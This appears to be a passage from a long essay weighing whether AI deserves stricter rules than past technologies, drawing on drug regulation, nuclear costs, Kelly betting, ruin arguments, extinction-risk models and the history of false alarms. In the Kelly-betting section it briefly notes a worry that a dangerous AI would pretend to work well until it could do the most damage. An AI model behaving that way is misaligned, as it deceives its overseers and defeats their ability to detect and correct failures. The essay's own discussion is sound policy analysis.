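Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The bill had grown out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices and had stalled until he gave the thalidomide story to the *Washington Post*. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call the law a second and worse disaster. They argue that it would have done little or nothing to stop thalidomide, and that it has caused deaths for six decades by reducing the number of good drugs.

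The number of innovative drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. But the decline began some months before the law took effect, and similar declines occurred in other countries. Thalidomide had also frightened the public, and companies may have become more careful on their own. A later study that used only data from the 1970s still found that regulation had cut the introduction of new drugs by 60%. The law probably reduced innovation, but one can't attribute the whole drop to it.

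The critics' calculations leave out the drugs that nobody tries to sell. A reader of *Raised in Technophilia* asked how many quacks never bring a useless medicine to market because they know it would fail review, and how doctors would know what works without review. Gieringer partly concedes the point, noting that the old trade in worthless patent medicines was often extremely lucrative and that patients may take up a new drug faster when they trust the process behind it. Requiring approval also produces knowledge, because a company that could sell a drug without proof would have much less reason to pay for a trial that might show it doesn't work.

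Gieringer would nevertheless abolish mandatory approval and let companies sell unapproved drugs under a prominent warning. His data can't tell us whether that would be wise, because he compares the United States with other countries that regulated drugs, only less strictly. *Surgery Works Well Without the FDA*, another forum post, offers surgery as a test. No agency approves new operations in the way the FDA approves drugs, yet deaths in hospital among emergency surgery patients in Scotland fell by more than two thirds between 1997 and 2016. But a surgeon usually learns within days whether a patient has survived. The antibiotic chloramphenicol killed one patient in every 25,000 to 50,000, which is too rare for an individual doctor to notice. (It was also too rare for the trials of the time, so approval would not have caught it either.)

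There is good evidence that the FDA took too long to review important drugs, and that faster review saved more life than it lost. This doesn't show that patients would be better off if drugs needed no approval at all.

### Why reactors became so expensive

American nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity or less, in 2010 dollars. Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much, according to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). The number of federal regulatory guides on reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and a 1980 study attributed a 176% increase in the cost of a plant to new rules between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

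Many of the new rules applied to plants already under construction. Builders had to tear out finished work, which disrupted the work around it, and engineers had to redesign systems while thousands of workers waited. Builders also had more paperwork. At one plant, they had to record which reel each safety-related wire came from and which crew installed it. Such requirements drove many manufacturers out of the business, and some nuclear-grade parts came to cost 50 times as much as ordinary industrial ones.

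The most careful attempt to separate the causes attributes a smaller share to regulation than critics often suggest. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and on-site supervision. It also examined the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor. About 30% of the rise in that building's cost from 1976 to 2017 came from safety staff and inspections interfering with the work. Another 30% came from redesign, and most of the rest came from falling productivity that no regulation had directly required. In a survey of workers at six plants, for instance, 27% of their unproductive time was due to missing tools and materials.

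IFP goes beyond the study by reporting the 30% as a minimum share of the rise in the cost of whole plants. The study's figure concerns only the direct cost of the containment building, which was 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. But even for that building, 30% may understate the effect of regulation. Designers changed the building partly for safety, and constant rule changes can demoralise workers and disrupt schedules. Eash-Gates and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate these influences.

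Inflation and interest rates also contributed to the rising cost of nuclear plants. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an early government document that put the increase from 1967 to 1968 at 15–20%. About 6 percentage points of that came from more expensive labour and materials, which also raised the price of coal plants.

Outside America, France and Finland have also had severe overruns on recent reactors, and costs rose in most countries until the 1980s. South Korea seems to be an exception, but nobody has independently audited its figures. The US Navy and several foreign regulators also follow the principle of keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", which critics blame for American costs, and some of them apply it sensibly. *The consequences of high SMR operating costs in electricity markets* (2026) finds that the small reactors now on offer would struggle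 mainly because they cost too much to run, which cheaper construction wouldn't fix.

Some of the early rules were also too weak. Until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, designers had not considered earthquakes.

The comparison with coal is much clearer. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* puts coal at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power at about 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. The coal figure comes from European plants with good pollution controls, and the global average may be 4 to 9 times higher. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so generating that electricity from European coal instead would kill roughly 200 people a year.

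Strict rules may be what keeps a technology's death rate low, so a low rate doesn't prove that the technology is overregulated. But even if looser rules had made reactors a hundred times deadlier, they would still have killed only about an eighth as many people as coal for the same amount of electricity. So wherever rules made nuclear power too expensive and utilities burned coal instead, the rules very probably increased deaths. It is harder to say how often that happened, because it depends on how much of the expense came from the rules.

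Housing is the third industry on Yudkowsky's list. Economists widely blame zoning for high rents in cities such as San Francisco, and environmental review delays projects that need federal approval. The Roots of Progress reports that by 2020 agencies were taking more than four and a half years on average to complete a full environmental statement. As in drug approval, the incentives favour refusal, since the neighbours can vote in local elections and the people who would have moved in usually can't. But zoning mostly restricts what people may do with land, whatever technology they build with. So although housing is good evidence that governments can overregulate, it is weak evidence about how they treat inventions.

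### Rules that came too late

American refiners began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and within two years workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning. The United States didn't start to phase out the fuel until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. In Britain, a factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but the government didn't ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999.

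Medicine has examples too. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. Congress then gave the FDA power to review drugs for safety before sale, but a drug was approved automatically if the agency didn't answer within 60 days. The next fifteen years were the golden age of antibiotics, so requiring approval before sale need not stifle an industry. In Japan, the diarrhoea drug clioquinol gave about 11,000 people a nerve disease that blinded or crippled many of them. The FDA had banned its sale without a prescription nine years before Japan took it off the market, and even Gieringer thinks an American-style review could probably have prevented the outbreak.

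Coal, nuclear power's main rival, may be the largest case of underregulation. Our World in Data estimates that burning fossil fuels for electricity kills between 1.1 and 2.55 million people each year. The comparison that makes nuclear power look overregulated therefore also suggests that coal is badly underregulated.

The theory about blame helps to explain both kinds of failure. Thalidomide and reactor accidents produce victims whom journalists can find, and officials react strongly. Lead and coal smoke slowly harm whole populations, so hardly anyone can prove which product harmed them. Officials who allow these products escape blame, just as they do when they delay a good drug. Leaded petrol and coal also had large industries to defend them, whereas an invention that nobody sells yet has few defenders. On this account, governments tend to be too strict with new products whose dangers are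 easy to see, and too lenient with established products that cause harm slowly.

### From three industries to "most technology"

Critics of regulation study drugs, reactors and housing because something has clearly gone wrong there. Nobody has measured whether the rules are too strict across a random sample of technologies, which would probably show less overregulation than these cases do. Most new products need no prior approval, so evidence that prior approval does harm doesn't apply to them. Even The Roots of Progress, which argues for moving beyond prior approval, says that building codes, restaurant inspections and driving licences have probably made people safer without crippling the activities they regulate.

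Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity regulates technology too much "in many cases", which is easier to defend than the claim that it overregulates most technology. Slow drug approval and costly nuclear power are important enough to justify much of their anger, even if regulation accounts for only part of the cost of reactors. But the evidence doesn't establish a general bias towards overregulation across technology as a whole, and anyone who argues from such a bias should also have to explain why leaded petrol was regulated too little.

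## Why would a risk to everyone call for different rules?

Scott Alexander, the blogger who excused the FDA's officials for their caution, shares most of Yudkowsky's complaint about regulation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), he agrees that opponents of nuclear power did great harm, and he says much the same about research ethics boards and planning rules. He would still treat AI differently, mainly because of an argument from the mathematics of gambling.

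Suppose a casino offers one bet a day on a coin toss, in which a gambler either doubles her stake or loses it. One gambler is slightly psychic and wins 75% of the time, so each dollar she stakes returns $1.50 on average. How much of her money should she stake?

She gets the highest average by staking everything each time. After five bets, her $1,000 becomes about $7,600 on average (1,000 × 1.5⁵). But she has only a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of winning all five and having $32,000, and a 76% chance of having nothing. After 40 bets the average is about $11 billion, but she has only one chance in 100,000 of having any money left.

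Kelly betting, which takes its name from the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, avoids this. Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of her money each time and wins with probability *p*. A win multiplies her money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

per bet. This is largest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, which is one half when *p* is 75%. The growth is then about 0.13 per bet, or 14%. If she wins 30 of her 40 bets, as she should expect to, her $1,000 becomes about $187,000. If she regularly stakes more than about 84% of her money, she will almost certainly lose nearly all of it in the end, even though every single bet is in her favour.

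Alexander thinks science and technology are a very good bet that society should keep making. Society lost that bet on leaded petrol and thalidomide and mostly recovered. More nuclear power might have meant one or two more Chernobyls, in exchange for cheap energy and far fewer deaths from pollution. But with a technology that could destroy the world, society bets everything at once. In his example, each gamble has even odds of going well. After ten gambles like nuclear power, some people have died in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If the ten gambles are like AI, there is only one chance in 1,024 that anyone is still alive at the end.

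### What the casino leaves out

The figure of 1 in 1,024 depends on the even odds that Alexander assumes for the example. If each gamble carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and if each carried a 1% risk, it would have a 90% chance.

The Kelly stake is also the best one only for someone whose utility is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of her money is worth the same to her. Someone who valued every dollar equally should stake everything every time, accepting almost certain ruin for the sake of enormous average winnings. For the logarithmic gambler, going broke is infinitely bad, so she would stake everything only if she were certain to win (2*p* − 1 equals one only when *p* does). Applied literally to civilisation, the rule would forbid any technology with any chance of causing extinction. Alexander doesn't go that far. He supposes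 that the first vaccination had a 0.000000001% chance of producing a pathogen that killed everybody, and he finds the idea of a world that never tries to build AI depressing. So his view of AI depends on how large he thinks the risk is, which he can't get from the Kelly formula.

Kelly's gambler can bet part of her money and keep the rest for later bets. People can also develop a technology gradually. A company can release a weak AI system, see what goes wrong, and then build a slightly stronger one, much like a gambler who makes small bets and raises the stake as she wins. This is a good answer to Alexander if the early failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from, but he worries that a dangerous AI would pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

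A gambler can also leave the casino and lose nothing, but people who refuse a technology still face the diseases and other harms it might have cured or prevented.

One part of the argument survives these objections. Thierer's case for learning by trial and error relies on people usually being able to try again after a failure, but extinction would prevent every later attempt, including those that would have turned out well.

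### Ruin

Statisticians and insurers call a loss of this kind ruin. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb, with Read and colleagues (2014), built a version of the precautionary principle around it in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They point out that a small risk of ruin looks reasonable each time one takes it, but that the risks add up. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 7,000 exposures is about 50%, and the chance of surviving 50,000 is below 1%.

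They also argue that cost-benefit analysis fails here. They measure harm by how much it destroys and how long the destruction lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They conclude that whoever proposes an action that risks extinction must show with near certainty that it is safe. Waiting for evidence of danger would be useless, because the evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Unlike Thierer, they think uncertainty about possible ruin is itself a reason for caution.

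Taleb and colleagues' principle is much narrower than the Wingspread version because it applies only to harm that can spread through a whole system. It does not cover a person crossing the road carelessly, since that does not cause everyone else to die in traffic. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the damage from an accident stays fairly local, but they would worry about nuclear power at a large scale.

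But treating the harm as infinite weakens their own argument. If refusing a technology also leaves some chance of extinction, say from a pandemic the technology could have stopped, then both choices have an infinite expected cost and the calculation cannot rank them. The warning about repeated exposure also assumes the risk stays roughly constant. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving them all.

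A more practical worry is that they used the principle to argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops, because the plants can breed with wild relatives and the same few varieties cover enormous areas. By 2014 almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified. A defect could therefore spread widely, but that gives little reason to expect human extinction rather than some terrible harvests followed by a change of seed. They compare the argument that such crops would reduce hunger to urging poor people to play Russian roulette. They exempt antibiotics as long as the use stays local, but doctors prescribe antibiotics all over the world and bacteria carry resistance across borders.

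The mathematics of ruin can't determine which technologies threaten ruin, so someone has to judge. If that judgement is wrong, a principle that ignores benefits makes the mistake very damaging. Still, the distinction between local and spreading harm is useful, because a pathogen, unlike a reactor accident, can reproduce.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares research to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

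Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long or confiscated all the glass and metal. Among millions of people, a few would have wanted to destroy a city, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not have survived.

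His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

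A weapon can be hard to make and still threaten civilisation if a single success is enough. Bostrom imagines that five moderately skilled people could build one crude nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after one release, he expects civilisation would fall within a few years. A black ball could also tempt governments rather than terrorists, for instance by making it safe to strike first in a nuclear war, or it could kill everyone by accident.

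Because of the risk the urn illustrates, Bostrom would slow down particular dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speed up technologies that protect people. He calls a ban on technology in general hopeless, and says that if one did succeed, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. The physicist Michael Nielsen reaches a similar view in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He expects that science will one day find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Whether a recipe works often depends on what defences exist, so it matters whether the recipe or the defence is developed first. But against some recipes, such as an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would be to suppress the research that leads to them.

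On Bostrom's account, making exceptions for two technologies may not be enough, because nobody can tell whether the next invention will be catastrophic. He says a general defence would require far stronger global governance and constant surveillance of everyone. He imagines people wearing cameras and microphones around their necks, and calculates that at $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system, because he considers them well known. The forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts for the sake of argument that some possible technologies are catastrophic, but still rejects the surveillance. For anyone who dislikes strong government, restricting a few dangerous technologies early is arguably better than needing a police state later, though this works only if people can recognise the dangerous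 ones in advance.

### A break-even probability

Catastrophe does not have to be infinitely bad for it to change the rules. Let *p* be the probability that a technology kills everyone, *B* the benefit if it works, and *L* what people lose if it doesn't. Building it is worthwhile on average when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which means when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose that eight billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that the technology would give each person ten more. If only these people count, *B* is 80 billion years of life and *L* is 320 billion. Now suppose that humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size, and that future generations count equally. That adds 80 trillion years of life to the loss. It adds nothing to the gain if people can build the technology safely later, because future generations will have it either way.

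| Whose lives count | Break-even risk | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 20% | Build | Don't build |
| People now alive and those of the next 10,000 years | 0.1% | Wait | Wait |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% will therefore disagree about whether to wait if they care only about people alive today. If both also count distant descendants, they will agree to wait.

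The second row depends heavily on the assumption that waiting is possible. If the choice were between building the technology now and never having it, giving it up would also deprive descendants of its benefit. Suppose it would add a quarter to their years of life, as it does for the living. Then *B* is a quarter of *L* in both rows, and the break-even risk is 20% again. Concern for future generations is therefore a strong reason to delay a dangerous technology until it is safer, but a much weaker reason to give it up for good.

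Waiting can also be dangerous. If the future counts for a great deal, the benefit to people alive now hardly affects the decision, which depends mainly on how waiting changes the total risk of extinction. Suppose building now carries a 10% risk, and waiting would reduce this to 2% while exposing humanity to another 1% from other causes. Waiting would then cut the total risk from 10% to about 3%. But if nobody learns anything useful during the delay, the risk from building stays at 10% and waiting only adds the other 1%.

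### How much is growth worth?

Economists have put more realistic benefits into this kind of calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He starts from the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% annual risk of extinction therefore costs each person about 6% of a year's consumption, so AI is worth using if it makes consumption grow by 10% a year. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and people should switch it off immediately. Jones made up these two risks to illustrate the tradeoff, and they show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

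As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop running the AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a number, γ. With logarithmic utility, γ is 1, and each doubling of consumption adds as much welfare as the last. In that case, at a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

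The difference is so large because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, an average American's welfare today is 6 by Jones's numbers, and the maximum is 7. Infinite wealth would raise it by a sixth, while losing the gamble would reduce it to zero. The break-even formula then gives a maximum risk of one in seven. Jones's figure is half that, 7.1%, because ordinary growth would raise welfare towards the ceiling even without the gamble.

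His fuller model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI. These are the highest risks they should accept:

| | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI gives infinite consumption | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the results for logarithmic utility unappealing. With infinite consumption they do look absurd, since he shows that people should then accept any risk short of certain extinction. The last column is harder to dismiss because a longer life, unlike more money, can make up for a high risk of death, since the gain and the loss are of the same kind. There, people accept about a one in four chance of extinction in return for living to 200 instead of 100.

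In Jones's model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI also extends lives. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because he holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives permanently increase the population. This result compares having AI now with never having it, which is the comparison least favourable to waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay AI until the risk falls. Houlden (2024) extended the model for effective altruists to include progress on safety during a pause. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile.

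Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says this could justify lower limits. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that gambling with the species differs from gambling with individual lives would find the table too permissive.

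### The people who die while waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the harm of delaying superintelligence by the number of people who would die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die without it, and he rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

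His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live about another 1,400 years. With *L* at 40 years and *B* at 1,360, building superintelligence raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

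These limits apply to a choice between launching AI now and never launching it. When Bostrom allows for delay, the best delay depends on how fast researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If they remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years, and if they remove half, it is about four. If they remove only 1%, it is best to launch at once, because too many people would die while the risk slowly fell. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best delay in this last case is 29 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for much less.

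Even the longer delays in Bostrom's model leave a lot of danger. In the nine-year case, his formula implies a launch when the chance of extinction is still about 19%, because living people would gain more from launching then than from another year of research.

He suspects that safety research will go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. So he recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Yudkowsky would presumably object that such a system could be too dangerous to have even before it is fully used.

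Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and says he leaves future generations for later work. His argument depends heavily on this choice. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or nearly 8% of the people now alive. To save as many living people as would die during it, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by up to 8 percentage points. If people who live over the next 10,000 years also count, a small fraction of one point would be enough. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that very long delays can be right, in theory, if they lower existential risk and future people count.

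Other people who give weight to future generations still accept some risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of building advanced AI against the danger that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. On his model, humanity should wait as long as another year reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk from other dangers during that year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also points out that selfish developers should take bigger risks, because they care about their own survival and not about the generations after them.

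The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, strongly disagrees with Bostrom, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should want superintelligence sooner because they have less time to wait, but only if the risk is low enough that they can expect to live longer with superintelligence than without it.

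Bostrom doesn't claim his models settle policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret military programmes, a build-up of computing power that makes later progress more sudden, and a temporary halt that becomes permanent. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So they disagree with him about how dangerous an early launch would be, how much the delay would help, and whose interests count.

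### Does this justify banning everything?

Almost any technology has a tiny chance of causing extinction. If extinction is bad enough, it might seem that governments would have to ban everything.

With finite numbers this often doesn't follow. Alexander's invented risk for the first vaccination was 0.000000001%, or one in 100 billion. If extinction would destroy 80 trillion years of life, as in the example above, the expected loss from that risk is about 800 years, which is what 20 people lose if they each die 40 years early. The benefits of vaccination easily outweigh that. But they wouldn't if the future were a billion times larger, as it might be if people settled other planets, or if the loss were infinite, as Taleb and his co-authors assume.

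They reply that some risks are zero for practical purposes. Nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end the world through some chain of consequences, because nature has survived trillions of similar small disturbances. The Loch Ness monster could harm only people at Loch Ness. These answers work for those two examples, but a really new technology has no comparable safety record, and some new technologies could affect the whole world.

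A better answer is that refusing a technology has tiny imaginable risks too. Ordinary disease might weaken a world without vaccines so much that the next plague would kill everyone. Nobody can say whether this is more or less likely than a vaccine producing a super-pathogen. When no evidence or plausible mechanism favours one story over the other, it is reasonable to ignore both and weigh the ordinary costs and benefits. A known mechanism changes this. Researchers who make a deadly virus more transmissible have created a specific way for many people to die, and there is no equally specific story about how refraining would kill them.

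A calculation that a risk is tiny is not enough reason to ignore it, because the calculation may be wrong. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly found that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a bomb called Castle Bravo would explode with the force of 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the earlier one. If even one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, a calculated risk of one in a billion is not very reassuring.

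Yudkowsky's case for a ban does not involve tiny probabilities. Even a 1% risk is a billion times larger than the one in Alexander's vaccination example. A 1% risk would fall below every limit in Jones's table, but it would still be ten times too high for someone who counts the people of the next 10,000 years and believes that humanity can wait.

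## Do past false alarms count against the exception?

Critics of the exception for AI often point out that opponents of earlier technologies also thought the technology they opposed was a special case, and were usually wrong. If that record counts against Yudkowsky, it lowers the probability his case mainly depends on.

Some versions of the argument are careless. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. Oddly, one of its examples is a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would kill tens of millions. Covid arrived within months. It killed 7 million people over three years by the official count, and the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million deaths above normal in the first two years alone.

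The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more careful version of this argument in *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working at OpenAI. He recalls the activists of the 1970s and 1980s who fought nuclear power and, as far as he has read, never doubted that they were saving the world. He argues that they drove up the cost of reactors, which made the world burn more fossil fuel and helped to cause the climate crisis. Regulation explains only part of that cost, but the activists were wrong to compare reactors with perfect safety when the alternative was coal. Opponents of AI could be making the same mistake.

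Aaronson allows that the nuclear story could have another twist, for instance if warming from fossil fuels turned out to hold off an ice age. He also declines to endorse any detailed forecast about AI, whether utopian or apocalyptic. He says he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. So the nuclear story alone isn't enough reason for him to go ahead, because he still has to judge whether the risk from AI is below 2%.

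### The comparison with Paul Ehrlich

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* forecast mass famine. Ehrlich said the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years". The world's population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and farming became productive enough to feed it. The newsletter repeats a question from Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich, about how many years must pass without the world ending before a forecaster concludes that his reason for predicting it was wrong.

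Yudkowsky's position makes this question hard to answer. He says that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence, so the years in which nobody builds one don't count against him. Pessimists Archive quotes one statement with a rough date, that children conceived in 2022 have only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of them will start in about 2028, but even if they all do, that won't refute the claim that they had a fair chance. Ehrlich at least made forecasts that events could refute. People have good reason to trust a forecaster less if he can't be shown wrong before the disaster, unless he also makes predictions that they can check along the way.

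The comparison is more useful as a warning about what frightened governments do. Pessimists Archive blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. That exaggerates his influence, since India had started a national family planning programme in 1952. But both governments coerced millions of people because they feared overpopulation. Ehrlich's warning also did little to increase the harvests, because plant breeders had been working on high-yield wheat since the 1940s. Yudkowsky also wants states to use force if necessary, so if he is wrong, the harm will go beyond delayed inventions.

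### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 an engineer named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* responded with a history of tech panics, including scribes smashing printing presses and newspaper worries about radio's effect on children. It still recommended an international body to govern AI, modelled on a central bank, so someone can think the alarm is exaggerated and still want exceptional rules.

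Michael Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. It notes that both President Trump and Lina Khan, President Biden's antitrust regulator, had just said much the same. Lind thinks people who call for comprehensive regulation wrongly treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in defence, commerce and medicine. If he is right, there is also no single set of past technologies to compare AI with. Khan said that prosecutors can already charge companies that release dangerous products, but prosecution would not help if AI caused human extinction.

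Covid is a poor example of a false alarm, because the virus killed millions of people, but people still dispute the response. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that governments acting to prevent a catastrophe can present their failures as necessities, and that their conduct during Covid gives little reason to trust them with AI. Thomas Friedman, in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, instead calls Covid a failure of imagination and says he would rather cry wolf wrongly than be eaten. Both could be right about Covid, since governments can respond badly to a real danger.

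In *Regulate or die!*, Mark Honigsbaum (2026) likened the fear of AI to the fear of gain-of-function research. Amodei had described five cases in which researchers used Claude to modify viruses, including one aimed at helping a dangerous bird flu spread between mammals. The virologist Kristian Andersen replied that many of the examples were basic research with scary names. Honigsbaum said he was in no position to judge, but he thought the risks were real but easy to over-hype. He quoted the journalist Carl Zimmer, who observed that biological weapons have caused very few known deaths since the Second World War, but added that the lack of a disaster so far doesn't mean there will never be one.

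Honigsbaum set aside the dispute over Covid's origins, which is a major omission. If the virus escaped from a laboratory that was altering coronaviruses, the people who warned about such work were right, and millions died. The accuracy of past alarms about dangerous biology therefore depends largely on one unresolved case.

### Which past cases count?

Scott Alexander agrees with Aaronson about nuclear power, but he argues in Astral Codex Ten that people may judge a case on its own details, which forecasters call taking the inside view. In his example, Osama bin Laden opens a supervirus laboratory and defends it by saying that exaggerated fear of progress has killed more people than progress has. Critics could reasonably reply that this is bin Laden running a supervirus laboratory. Alexander acknowledges that the argument is weakened because opponents of every technology have some story about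 why the one they oppose is different.

Taking the outside view means setting such stories aside and estimating from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The estimate depends largely on which class is chosen. New technologies in general have made people better off, and none has caused extinction. Weapons of mass destruction haven't caused extinction either, but governments have put nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under special treaties, and few people call that overregulation. Aaronson himself mentions that nuclear explosives could have deflected asteroids or redirected rivers, and that governments decided in the 1960s not to normalize such uses.

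Nuclear executives told the public that their reactors were safe, whereas several AI executives now ask for restraint. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) suggests that these executives may want to slow a ruinously expensive race, form a cartel or forestall outside regulation. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who build a technology must know best. These are good reasons to give the executives' warnings less weight, but they don't show that the warnings are false.

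In another Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander replies to someone who had argued that people once feared coffee and coffee turned out fine. One such case shows only that false alarms happen. To make the record useful, he says, a critic would have to show that panics are more common than ignored warnings, and he lists tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin among the dangers people ignored. Someone who goes looking for false alarms will find them however rare they are. Alexander admits that his own side does this too, by repeating the story that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. (The coffee example isn't even a good one, since kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolutions, and they did.)

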